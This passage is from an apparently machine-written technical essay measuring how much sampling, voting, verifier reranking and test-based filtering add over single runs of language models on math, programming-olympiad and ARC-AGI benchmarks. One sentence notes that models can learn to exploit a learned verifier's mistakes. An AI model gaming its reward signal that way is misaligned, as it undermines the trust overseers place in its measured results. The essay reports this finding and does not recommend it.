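| LaMDA | GSM8K | 40 | 17.1 | 27.7 | 13% |
| PaLM | GSM8K | 40 | 56.5 | 74.4 | 41% |
| Minerva | GSM8K | 40 | 58.8 | 78.5 | 48% |
| PaLM, tuned on its votes | GSM8K | 32 | 73.5 | 82.1 | 32% |
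| GPT-4o | AIME 2024 | 64 | 9.3 | 13.4 | 5% |
| o1-preview | AIME 2024 | 64 | 44.6 | 56.7 | 22% |
| o1 | AIME 2024 | 64 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | AIME 2024 | 16 | 77.9 | 86.7 | 40% |

Among the ordinary models on GSM8K, voting removed a larger share of errors the better the model was on its own. The tuned PaLM was the best of the four alone, yet voting helped it less than it helped PaLM or Minerva, as one would expect if training had already removed some of the errors that voting corrects. On AIME, by contrast, voting removed a larger share of o1's errors than of GPT-4o's, and a still larger share of R1-Zero's. Reinforcement learning made these models far better at the exam, but the scores show no sign that it replaced the benefit of independent attempts. This may be because a mistake in a single run can influence the later checks, while a new sample starts without it. AIME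 has so few problems, however, that the difference between 35% and 40% could easily be due to chance.

Voting helped less on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. It raised o1-preview's score from 73.3% to 78.3%, but o1's only from 77.3% to 78.0%, a 3% reduction in errors. On the biology questions, o1's score fell slightly, from 69.2% to 68.4%. Wrong answers can spread across fewer options in multiple choice than on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, but this cannot fully explain o1's small gain, because o1-preview gained five points on the same questions. Perhaps o1 gave the same answer more consistently, right or wrong, which left little for a vote to correct.

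Voting with a reasoning model also takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 tokens per competition problem, so a vote over 16 samples would take about 140,000. A single run can be shorter on easy problems, but a vote with a fixed number of samples repeats every problem equally often, regardless of difficulty.

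## Reranking mathematical solutions with a verifier

In reranking, a verifier picks the best of n sampled solutions. This can succeed where majority voting fails, because it needs only one correct solution, even if a wrong answer is more common.

### What a verifier can and cannot add

Reranking fails if every sample is wrong, or if the verifier gives a wrong solution the highest score. If each sample has a probability p of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n samples is right is

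1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem in one of 20 attempts on average (p = 0.05) would solve it about 96% of the time with 64 samples (n = 64) and a perfect verifier. A later model would have to be right in about 96% of its single runs to do as well without a verifier.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using it with an average score can give a misleading result. A model that has a 10% chance of solving each problem in half of a test, and no chance of solving the rest, also averages 5%. With 64 samples per problem, even a perfect verifier would raise its score only to about 50%.

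Real verifiers also make mistakes. Suppose a verifier approves 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and the program returns one of the approved solutions at random. When p = 0.05, there are so many wrong solutions that the returned one is right only 32% of the time:

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

More samples would not help, because the verifier would still approve right and wrong solutions in the same proportion. If it approved only 1% of wrong solutions, the program would be right about 80% of the time with 64 samples. So on hard problems, a verifier has to be very good at rejecting wrong solutions.

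### The GSM8K verifiers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K and a method for reranking solutions to its problems. They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, on about 7,500 problems with written solutions. They then sampled 100 solutions to each problem from the fine-tuned model and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict these labels. On each test problem, the fine-tuned model generated 100 solutions with access to a calculator, and the verifier chose one.

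Scores for the largest, 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 appear only in a chart. Wei and colleagues give them as 33% without the verifier and 55% with it, while *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022) gives 35% and 57%. Either way, the verifier removed about a third of the errors. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed the 175-billion-parameter model without one.

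Cobbe and colleagues found two limits to reranking. Longer fine-tuning kept improving the generator's single guesses, but it reduced the share of problems with at least one right solution among 100, because the model became overconfident and its samples less varied. So they stopped fine-tuning after two passes through the training data. With the smaller model, accuracy also fell when the verifier chose from more than 400 solutions. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

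A single run matched the verifier's score within about six months. Narang and Chowdhery (April 2022) reported in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that PaLM scored 58% with eight examples in its prompt. The margin is too small to be a clear win, since *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) reports 54.9% for the same model. This looks like overtaking, because PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and used chain-of-thought prompting, and nobody had trained it to do the verifier's job.

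In the verifier study, Cobbe and colleagues also estimated, by what they called a naive extrapolation, that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K, about 57,000 times the size of GPT-3. GPT-4 scored 92% 17 months later. Their extrapolation assumed that the training method would stay the same, but developers changed it.

### Checking every step

A label based on the final answer gives credit to a solution that is right by luck and does not show where a wrong solution fails. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared such labels with human judgments of each step. Uesato et al. had earlier found little difference between the two on GSM8K, but the later study used a stronger model, more human labels and the harder MATH problems.

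"Let's Verify Step by Step" used a version of GPT-4 with extra mathematical training to generate solutions. To train a process verifier, which judges each step, the researchers collected about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions. For labeling, they mostly chose wrong solutions that the current verifier rated highly, since labels on obvious mistakes would have improved it less. The verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. For comparison, the researchers trained an outcome verifier on about ten times as many solutions, labeled by whether the final answer was correct.

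Both verifiers then chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Lightman and colleagues report 78.2% accuracy for the process verifier, 72.4% for the outcome verifier and 69.6% for majority voting. The two verifiers had different training data, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the labels alone. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used the large process verifier in place of human labellers and trained small verifiers on identical solutions, and step labels still worked better.

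The process verifier could pick out correct solutions that the generator rarely produced. On one trigonometry problem, the generator was right only 0.1% of the time. By the formula above, 1,860 samples have about an 84% chance of including a correct solution, but a vote would almost certainly miss it. The process verifier gave a correct solution the top score. Lightman and colleagues chose this example because it was impressive, but the process verifier also beat voting on 234 questions from new exams, scoring 72.9% to 61.3% with 100 samples per question. The gap was widest on the AMC, a US mathematics competition, at 53.2% to 32.8%. The outcome verifier did worse than voting in the other three subjects, calculus, chemistry and physics.

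### When single runs passed 78.2%

OpenAI published the process verifier's result on 31 May 2023, and several models had beaten it in a single run by September 2024. That month, OpenAI reported 85.5% for o1-preview, which *HARP* (2024) identifies as a score on the 500-problem version of MATH. The lag was therefore at most about 15 months.

Matching the verifier did not require a reasoning model. On the same 500 problems, the September 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, solved 426, or 85.2%, with one sample of at most 8,192 tokens. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives 83.6% on MATH for a specialized 7-billion-parameter model. These models had probably trained on many similar problems, so their scores are weak evidence that they had learned to do what the verifier did.

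Verifiers helped such models less. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math scored 85.9% on MATH alone, 88.6% with a vote over eight samples and 89.8% when a verifier chose among eight. Across seven tests, the verifier beat voting by an average of only 0.6 points. On MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, reranking lowered the score from 80.8% to 80.1%, while voting raised it to 84.9%.

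*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested process verifiers on the same model and found a similar pattern. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on the human labels from 2023 averaged 68.6% across the seven tests, below the 70.2% from voting. A 72-billion-parameter verifier reached 70.7%.

In the same study, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math produced at least one right answer among eight samples on 87.3% of problems from three Chinese mathematics tests. Voting selected a right answer on 79.7% of problems, and the best process verifier did so on 82.6%. The verifier's improvement over voting was therefore about two fifths of what perfect selection would have achieved.

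### Reranking a reasoning model

OpenAI's o1 rose from 74% to 93% on the 2024 AIME when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 samples, which is probably the largest reranking gain reported for a reasoning model. This removed almost three quarters of o1's errors, compared with about a third when o1 voted over 64 samples. Some of the difference may come from the larger number of samples, but the gains from voting level off quickly as samples are added.

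OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, probably matched 93% in a single run. *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* describes o4-mini as the best model tested on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and it scored 92.7% on the 2025 exam without tools. If it did at least as well on the 2024 exam, the lag is seven months. The lag would be only three months if the version of o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024 had already matched the score. With a Python interpreter, o4-mini solved 99.5% of the 2025 problems, but OpenAI cautions against comparing that score with those of models without tools.

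### Gemini 1.5 Pro checks its own samples

A scaffold can also catch up with a trained model. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro as both generator and verifier, with no additional training. The model wrote 200 solutions to each problem, then checked each promising one 50 times in separate calls. In each check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and approved or rejected it. The program chose the solution with the highest share of approvals. If the top three were nearly tied and their answers differed, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

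| Test | Gemini 1.5 Pro alone | Vote over 200 | Self-checking of 200 | o1-preview, single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam | 1 of 15 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 | 467 | 428 |
| LiveBench Math | 104 of 200 | 118 | 135 | 131 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (logic and spatial puzzles) | 63 of 140 | 75 | 97 | 95 |

Self-checking beat voting on every test, and one AIME problem shows why. Only one of the 200 solutions reached the right answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. The right solution got a 98% approval rate, and none of those 124 got more than 36%. On MATH, however, self-checking without the pairwise comparisons solved 457 problems, fewer than voting. Zhao and colleagues explain that models often overlook errors in a single solution but find them more easily when two solutions disagree.

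On problems with at least one correct sample, this verifier chose a correct one more often as the pool grew, at least up to 200 samples. This was apparently because a larger pool was more likely to contain a clearly written correct solution. The GSM8K verifier had become less accurate with very large pools, but it was a much weaker model and scored solutions without writing out any reasoning.

The lead over o1-preview is less certain than it looks in the table. Except on MATH, where voting alone was enough to win, the lead is one to four problems, and each Gemini score comes from a single run of the whole procedure. Zhao and colleagues also took o1-preview's scores from public reports. When they ran o1-preview themselves, it scored 26% on AIME instead of 44%, but 77% on LiveBench Reasoning instead of 67%, above Gemini's 69%. A safer conclusion is that the scaffold brought an ordinary model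 to about the level of o1-preview.

The full procedure uses about 130 million output tokens per AIME problem, roughly as many as 15,000 average runs of DeepSeek-R1 on competition problems. Zhao and colleagues estimate the cost at $650 per problem. Dropping weak candidates early would reduce this to about $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checking would reduce it to $12.

An ordinary model with enough sampling and checking could get much of the benefit of reasoning training, so a well-designed scaffold in 2024 could have shown forecasters roughly what o1-preview would score. But the scaffolded result came out months after o1-preview. By then the full o1 had averaged about 11 of 15 on AIME, well above Gemini's 8. Google's own models soon moved further ahead. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports 88.0% on the 2025 AIME for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 17.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

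### Whether models learned to verify

Reasoning models are better than ordinary ones at checking solutions. Zhao and colleagues built a test from difficult cases left over from their experiment. In one task, models had to judge single solutions, and in another they had to pick the right one from a pair.

| Model | Wrong solutions rejected | Right choice from a pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 43.2% |
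| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.5% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, its reasoning version | 56.5% | 80.0% |
| o1-preview | 68.8% | 84.5% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 50% |

The two Gemini 2.0 models make the most useful comparison because they are closely related. The reasoning version was much better at choosing between two solutions and somewhat better at rejecting wrong ones. But it was slightly worse at spotting faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer (53.3% versus 60%), which is consistent with training that rewards final answers. All these models are now old, and current ones are probably much better at the task.

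Developers have also moved verifiers from the scaffold into training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several ways to reward good steps without having people label each one. One method, Math-Shepherd, samples several continuations from a partial solution and scores the latest step by the share that reach the known answer. Another, PRIME, learns step rewards from final-answer labels and keeps updating its reward model on the solver's new attempts. But DeepSeek avoided learned verifiers in R1's reasoning training, partly because a model can learn to exploit their mistakes.

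Being able to check a solution does not make an outside verifier useless, as o1's results show.

| Model | Test | Samples | Alone | With reranking | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | GSM8K | 100 | 33 | 55 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | MATH | 8 | 85.9 | 89.8 | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | MATH, 500 problems | 200 | 85.2 | 93.4 | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | AIME 2024, second exam | 200 | 6.7 | 53.3 | 50% |
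| o1 | AIME 2024 | 1,000 | 74.4 | 93 | 73% |

The verifiers and sample counts differ too much to show that reranking helps reasoning models more. Still, if o1 could already do everything the verifier did, reranking its answers with the scoring function should have improved its results much less. By the time of o4-mini, AIME scores were too close to the maximum to measure the effect well.

A smaller gain from reranking on a newer model would not prove that the model had learned to verify solutions. Zhao and colleagues warn that training for single-run accuracy may reduce the chance of finding a correct solution among many samples, as longer fine-tuning did with GPT-3. Reranking would then add less because the verifier would have fewer correct solutions to find. To distinguish the two explanations, a study would have to report both pass@k and the reranked score before and after training, using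 the same verifier and number of samples.

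## Sampling many programs and filtering them by tests

A scaffold can check candidate solutions to programming problems by running them. Contest problems come with a few example inputs and their correct outputs, so a scaffold can sample thousands of programs and discard every one that fails an example. It then groups the remaining programs by behaviour and submits a few of them.

Grouping the programs, or clustering, avoids wasted submissions. Suppose a problem asks for the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. The scaffold makes up some lists and runs every surviving program on them. Two programs that always give the same answers probably share an approach or a mistake, so submitting both would gain little. A program that fails only when every number is negative will give different answers on some lists and end up in another cluster. The scaffold doesn't need the right answers for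 these lists, because it only compares the programs with one another.

### AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2

In February 2022, DeepMind announced AlphaCode, the first AI system to do about as well as the median contestant in programming contests. Its successor, AlphaCode 2, used the same procedure with better models. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), several fine-tuned versions of Gemini Pro wrote up to a million C++ programs per problem. To make the programs more varied, the system changed the randomness of the sampling and the difficulty rating and topic tags in the prompt from one program to the next.

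Running the programs on the public examples removed about 95% of them, leaving about 50,000 per problem. The system clustered these by their behaviour on new inputs written by another model and kept the ten largest clusters, in effect a majority vote. A second fine-tuned Gemini Pro then estimated how likely each program was to be correct. The system submitted the highest-scoring program from each cluster until one passed or all ten had failed.

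AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. The share it solved rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each gain of the same size took several times as many samples. But AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples per problem to match AlphaCode with a million. Within 22 months, better models had made most of that sampling unnecessary, with some help from the new scoring model.

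### Two kinds of percentile

AlphaCode 2 reached an estimated 85th percentile on Codeforces in December 2023. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that o1 had reached the 89th, but the two companies calculated their percentiles differently. Google DeepMind estimated the share of entrants that AlphaCode 2 would have beaten in 12 contests. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives each model a rating from simulated Division 1 contests, which are for stronger competitors, and a corresponding percentile.

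AlphaCode's estimated standing among human competitors depends heavily on the method used. In 2022, DeepMind estimated its rating at 1238, higher than that of about 72% of recently active users. Google DeepMind later estimated that it would have beaten only 46% of the entrants in the 12 contests.

| System | Rating | Percentile | Selection outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode, February 2022 | 1238 (estimate) | 46th, among entrants | Filtering and clustering |
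| AlphaCode 2, December 2023 | about 1900 | 85th, among entrants | Filtering, clustering and scoring |
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | None |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 1258 | 62nd | None |
| o1, September 2024 | 1673 | 89th | None |
| o3, December 2024 | 2724 | 99.8th | None |

The rating of 1900 for AlphaCode 2 comes from Google DeepMind's remark that it ranked just between "Expert" and "Candidate Master", two Codeforces categories that meet at 1900. By this rating, o1 was still well behind AlphaCode 2, and o3 was the first OpenAI model to pass it, which makes the lag twelve months instead of nine. For the original AlphaCode, the lag was 31 months and ended with o1-preview.

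None of these lags strictly measures how long it took for a model to match a scaffold in a single run. According to its o1 announcement, OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem in its simulated contests, the same number as AlphaCode 2. OpenAI also trained o1 and o3 to run code while they reason. Still, at most ten attempts is far fewer than a million samples.

### The 2024 informatics olympiad

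In September 2024, OpenAI entered a more elaborate scaffold in the International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants. OpenAI had first trained o1 further with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and called the result o1-ioi.

Olympiad problems consist of subtasks, each with its own input limits and share of the points. OpenAI wrote a separate prompt for every subtask and sampled 10,000 solutions to each. The model also wrote programs that generate random test inputs and programs that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The scaffold kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it. Once it had 256 inputs, it put two solutions in the same cluster only if they gave identical outputs on all of them.

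A solution's score depended on a learned scoring function, its errors on the generated inputs and whether it failed the public examples. A cluster's score was the average score of its solutions, minus a penalty for each one the scaffold had already submitted. OpenAI tuned these penalties by simulating earlier olympiads. The scaffold then submitted solutions to the subtasks in rotation, starting with the hardest. When it solved an easier subtask, it rejected any solutions to harder versions that disagreed with the successful one on the easier inputs.

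The system scored 213 points out of 600, which placed it at the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The selection method therefore gained 57 points over random selection, or 28% of the about 206 additional points available in the samples.

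Simple filtering accounted for 285 of the 407 rating points that o1-ioi gained from selection on Codeforces. Its rating was 1807 without selection, 2092 after rejecting solutions that failed the public examples, and 2214 with the complete procedure.

### What o3 took over from the scaffold

In February 2025, OpenAI reported that a later checkpoint of o3 had scored 395.64 on the same olympiad problems with 50 submissions per problem. This was above both the gold threshold and o1-ioi's score with 10,000 submissions. The olympiad took place after the cut-off for o3's training data, and OpenAI searched the training set for the problems and did not find them.

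Unlike o1-ioi, o3 did much of its own checking. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, and compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs. This strategy emerged during reinforcement learning without OpenAI programming it, and it partly replaces the generated inputs and clusters in the 2024 scaffold.

| Part of the procedure | o1-ioi | o3 |
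|---|---|---|
| Dividing the problem | A separate prompt for every subtask | One prompt with the whole problem |
| Testing | The scaffold compared solutions on 256 generated inputs | The model wrote and ran its own tests within a run |
| Sampling | 10,000 solutions per subtask | 1,024 solutions per problem |
| Choosing 50 submissions | Clusters, a learned scoring function and tuned penalties | The 50 solutions that had used the most computation |
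| Final choice | The best score on each subtask counts | The same |

Training thus removed the need for hand-designed selection, but not for repeated sampling. OpenAI's conclusion that reinforcement learning "alone" can achieve such results goes too far, because a program outside o3 still collected 1,024 solutions and chose 50 of them by a rule, and the olympiad's grader then picked out the best.

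OpenAI published neither a one-sample score for o3 on these problems nor a score for 50 random solutions, so it is impossible to calculate a transfer fraction or tell how much the rule about computation helped. A better model with a simpler scaffold beat the complicated scaffold after five months, but how long it took for a single run to match that scaffold is unknown.

### Open-weight models at the 2025 olympiad

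Later work with open-weight models, which anyone can download, supplies some of the missing comparisons. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) describes GenCluster, a pipeline built around OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Like the o1-ioi scaffold, it samples solutions to each subtask and clusters them by their outputs. It then runs a tournament that compares one solution from each cluster with those of ten randomly chosen opponents. The model judges every match, and the pipeline submits solutions from the clusters with the most wins.

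Samadi and colleagues tested several ways of choosing 50 submissions per problem from the same pool of 5,000 solutions per subtask.

| Method of selection | Points at the 2025 olympiad |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277 |
| Largest clusters | 300 |
| Random | 300 |
| Vote on the outputs | 314 |
| Tournament, with a random solution from each cluster | 406 |
| Tournament, with the longest-reasoned solution from each cluster | 447 |

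The gold threshold was 438.3. Choosing programs by the length of their reasoning, much as OpenAI did with o3, worked worse than choosing at random. The rule may work only for some models, or o3's samples may have been so good that the rule hardly mattered. Voting helped little because correct programs are rare on problems this hard.

GenCluster used 7.3 billion tokens to generate solutions to six problems and as many again to run the tournament. OpenAI scored 533.29 in the same olympiad, enough for sixth place among the human contestants, but did not disclose its method.

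Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer samples in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. Their pipeline, GenCorrect, combines sampling with a revision loop of five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 solutions to the whole problem. The program then picks ten that differ as much as possible from one another, submits them, and receives their scores on each subtask. The next prompt contains these scores and three earlier solutions, so the model can concentrate on the subtasks it has not solved.

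Ficek and colleagues also measured how the models did with one sample per problem. Comparing those scores with the GenCluster result gives the residual gain, expressed here as a share of the points that the model misses on its own.

| Model | Scaffold | One sample | With the scaffold | Missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | GenCluster | 244 | 447 | 57% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | GenCorrect | 291 | 468 | 57% |
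| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | GenCorrect | 304 | 502 | 67% |

Both Nemotron models are NVIDIA models with extra training on contest problems. The larger one, Ultra-CC, was only slightly better with one sample, but it gained more from the scaffold. It trailed by 344 points to 361 in the first round, but it overtook the smaller model by making better use of the feedback. The scaffold needs informative feedback. At the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest, where a solution is either right or wrong, both models stopped improving after two or three rounds.

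No open-weight model in the comparison matched GenCluster's 447 points with one sample. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 396. gpt-oss-120b scored 244 with one sample, so the transfer fraction is (396 − 244) / (447 − 244), or 0.75. GLM-5.2 is a different and newer model, so its score is a case of overtaking, not evidence that it learned GenCluster's procedure. Among these models, the lag already exceeds ten months. A closed model may well have matched the score sooner, but Ficek and colleagues did not test any.

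### The 2026 olympiad

Ficek and colleagues ran a specially prepared version of Ultra-CC during the 2026 olympiad, before the organizers released the problems. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above the best human contestant's 498.27 and the gold threshold of 361.12. It was the first AI system to beat the top contestant on a set of olympiad problems. The system had the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the contestants, but it was not an official entrant and used up to 760 GPUs.

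To prepare for the contest, the team compressed the model so that it would write 3.7 times as fast, even though this cut its one-sample score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the points. The extra speed let them sample 1,000 solutions in the final round instead of 200, and they used generated tests to choose among them. The special preparation seems to have mattered little, since five later runs with the ordinary GenCorrect procedure averaged 521.72, still above the best human score.

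Between 2022 and 2026, the number of programs sampled per problem fell from up to a million to about one or two thousand. Olympiad problems are harder than most of AlphaCode's, so better models probably explain much of the drop. But the best published systems still sample many programs, and the scaffold still recovers more than half of the points the model misses on its own.

### Programs for ARC-AGI puzzles

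The same procedure suits ARC-AGI puzzles because every puzzle includes tests. A scaffold can prompt a model for a program that turns each example input into the matching output. If a program passes on all the examples, the scaffold can run it on the new grid. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, checks important results on unpublished puzzles. It accepts two answers per puzzle, so even the scores of models without a scaffold are pass@2 rather than pass@1.

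In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 2,000 programs per ARC-AGI puzzle and kept those that reproduced the puzzle's examples. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), this method scored 43%, while GPT-4o alone scored 5%. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of programs, and ARC Prize estimated that solving the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. It also found that o1-preview, the first reasoning model, scored only 18%, far below Greenblatt's scaffold.

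Three months later, o3-preview scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with more computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists six samples per puzzle for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher, though OpenAI's announcement made the results look like a model's own scores. At about 56,000 tokens per sample, the higher score took 57 million tokens per puzzle. OpenAI had also trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. By the definitions used here, o3-preview was a reasoning model inside a scaffold, so its scores are targets for later single runs to match.

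The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with less computation available. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort, even though it gave no answer to seven puzzles, which were counted as wrong. The medium-effort score passed Greenblatt's result from ten months earlier.

### ARC-AGI-2

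On ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize introduced in March 2025, the same o3 scored less than 3%. Scaffolds again took the lead first. In September 2025, Eric Pang reached 26.0% with a program that builds a library of useful Python functions as it solves puzzles. Two weeks later, Jeremy Berman reached 29.4% by generating and improving written instructions instead of code. The total run costs listed in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* work out to about $4 per puzzle for Pang and $30 for Berman.

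Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed both in November, scoring 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. The startup Poetiq then built a scaffold around Gemini 3 Pro that proposes solutions, checks them and improves them. ARC Prize (2025) verified its score of 54% at $31 per puzzle. About a week later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 52.9% for GPT-5.2, about one puzzle fewer out of 120. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* gives its cost as $1.90 per puzzle.

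| Scaffolded result | Score | Cost per puzzle | Model that matched it | Score | Cost per puzzle | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-AGI-1** | | | | | | |
| Greenblatt, June 2024 | 43% | $400 | o3, April 2025 | 53% | not given | 10 months |
| Berman, December 2024 | 53.6% | $29 | o3, April 2025 | 53% | not given | 4 months |
| o3-preview, 6 samples, December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 | 11 months |
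| o3-preview, 1,024 samples, December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 86.2% | not given | 12 months |
| **ARC-AGI-2** | | | | | | |
| Pang, September 2025 | 26.0% | $4 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 31% | $0.81 | 2½ months |
| Berman, September 2025 | 29.4% | $30 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 31% | $0.81 | 2 months |
| Poetiq, December 2025 | 54% | $31 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 52.9% | $1.90 | about a week |

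Four of these matches are ties, within one or two puzzles of the scaffolded score. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) gives the score and cost of Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-1. The costs for o3-preview are rough because OpenAI never sold it, so ARC Prize used a later model's price.

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5%, beating the 87.5%, and OpenAI said the cost fell about 390-fold, to roughly $12 per puzzle. This score may not come from a single run, however, since OpenAI described the earlier GPT-5 Pro as using parallel computation.

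Wherever the table gives both costs, the matching model was also cheaper than the scaffold, usually by a factor of more than ten, partly because prices fell. Specialized systems could be cheaper still. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a competition with a tight limit on computing, where the winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.20 per puzzle.

The short lags on ARC-AGI-2 do not show that models learned to do what the scaffolds did, because the lags also depend on when models were released. Pang published his result about eleven weeks before a major model release, Berman nine weeks before it, and Poetiq only days before the next one. Models may also have been trained on similar puzzles. In ARC Prize's tests, a version of Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. ARC Prize thinks such familiarity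 is raising scores, but could not tell by how much.

Scaffolds also kept helping. Poetiq's scaffold removed a third of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, and the company reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about twice the cost. With GPT-5.2, the scaffold reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for less than $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on its own, but on a different set of puzzles, so the 22-point difference is only a rough guide to how much the scaffold still added.

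### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A model can't play them in a single run in the strict sense, because a program has to return the result of every move to it. R&D World reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

By July 2026, several scaffolds had scored 99% or more on the public games. One of them, by Sergey Rodionov, uses a coding agent that writes a Python simulation of each game, checks it against what has happened so far and plans its moves inside the simulation. ARC Prize lists this scaffold at 99.0% for a total cost of $400, a score Rodionov reported himself.

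OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached a similar level in September, on games that ARC Prize had not published. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard program for connecting models to the games, which lets a model carry over only the notes it chooses to write. With a program that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9%, and the run cost less ($18,817 instead of $26,098). The standard score thus largely reflected the loss from interrupting the model. The higher score is the better one to compare with the scaffolds of July, because an agent that keeps its reasoning is closer to a single run. That comparison gives a lag of about two months, though the games were different.

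Astra also did some of the scaffolds' work unprompted. It invented a compact notation for the state of each game and the moves it planned. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote its own game models, search algorithms and planners, much as Rodionov's scaffold prompts an agent to do.

Slightly weaker models still benefited from explicit instructions. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared a general agent with one designed for ARC-AGI-3, using the same models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The specialized agent scored higher even though it contained no extra facts about the games. One difference was that its program restarted lost games automatically, whereas the general agent had to follow a written instruction to restart them. Automating restarts closed 34 to 60% of the gap. The specialized agent may also have benefited from using more computation, which the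 experiment did not control for.

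## Searching a tree of partial solutions

A scaffold that samples complete solutions wastes effort when a solution goes wrong early, because the model still writes the rest. A tree search evaluates partial solutions and drops the bad ones. The best-known example is Tree of Thoughts, whose main test was the Game of 24.

### One puzzle, step by step

An attempt that starts with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 ends after three moves, because each move combines two of the remaining numbers into one. Six pairs and four operations give 24 possible first moves, followed by 12 possible second moves and 4 possible third moves. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) gives the total as 1,152 paths (24 × 12 × 4). An ordinary computer program can try them all in an instant, so the game is hard only for a system that has to find its moves by writing text.

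Here are three of the possible openings:

| Opening | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes: (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes: (13 − 9) × 6 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |

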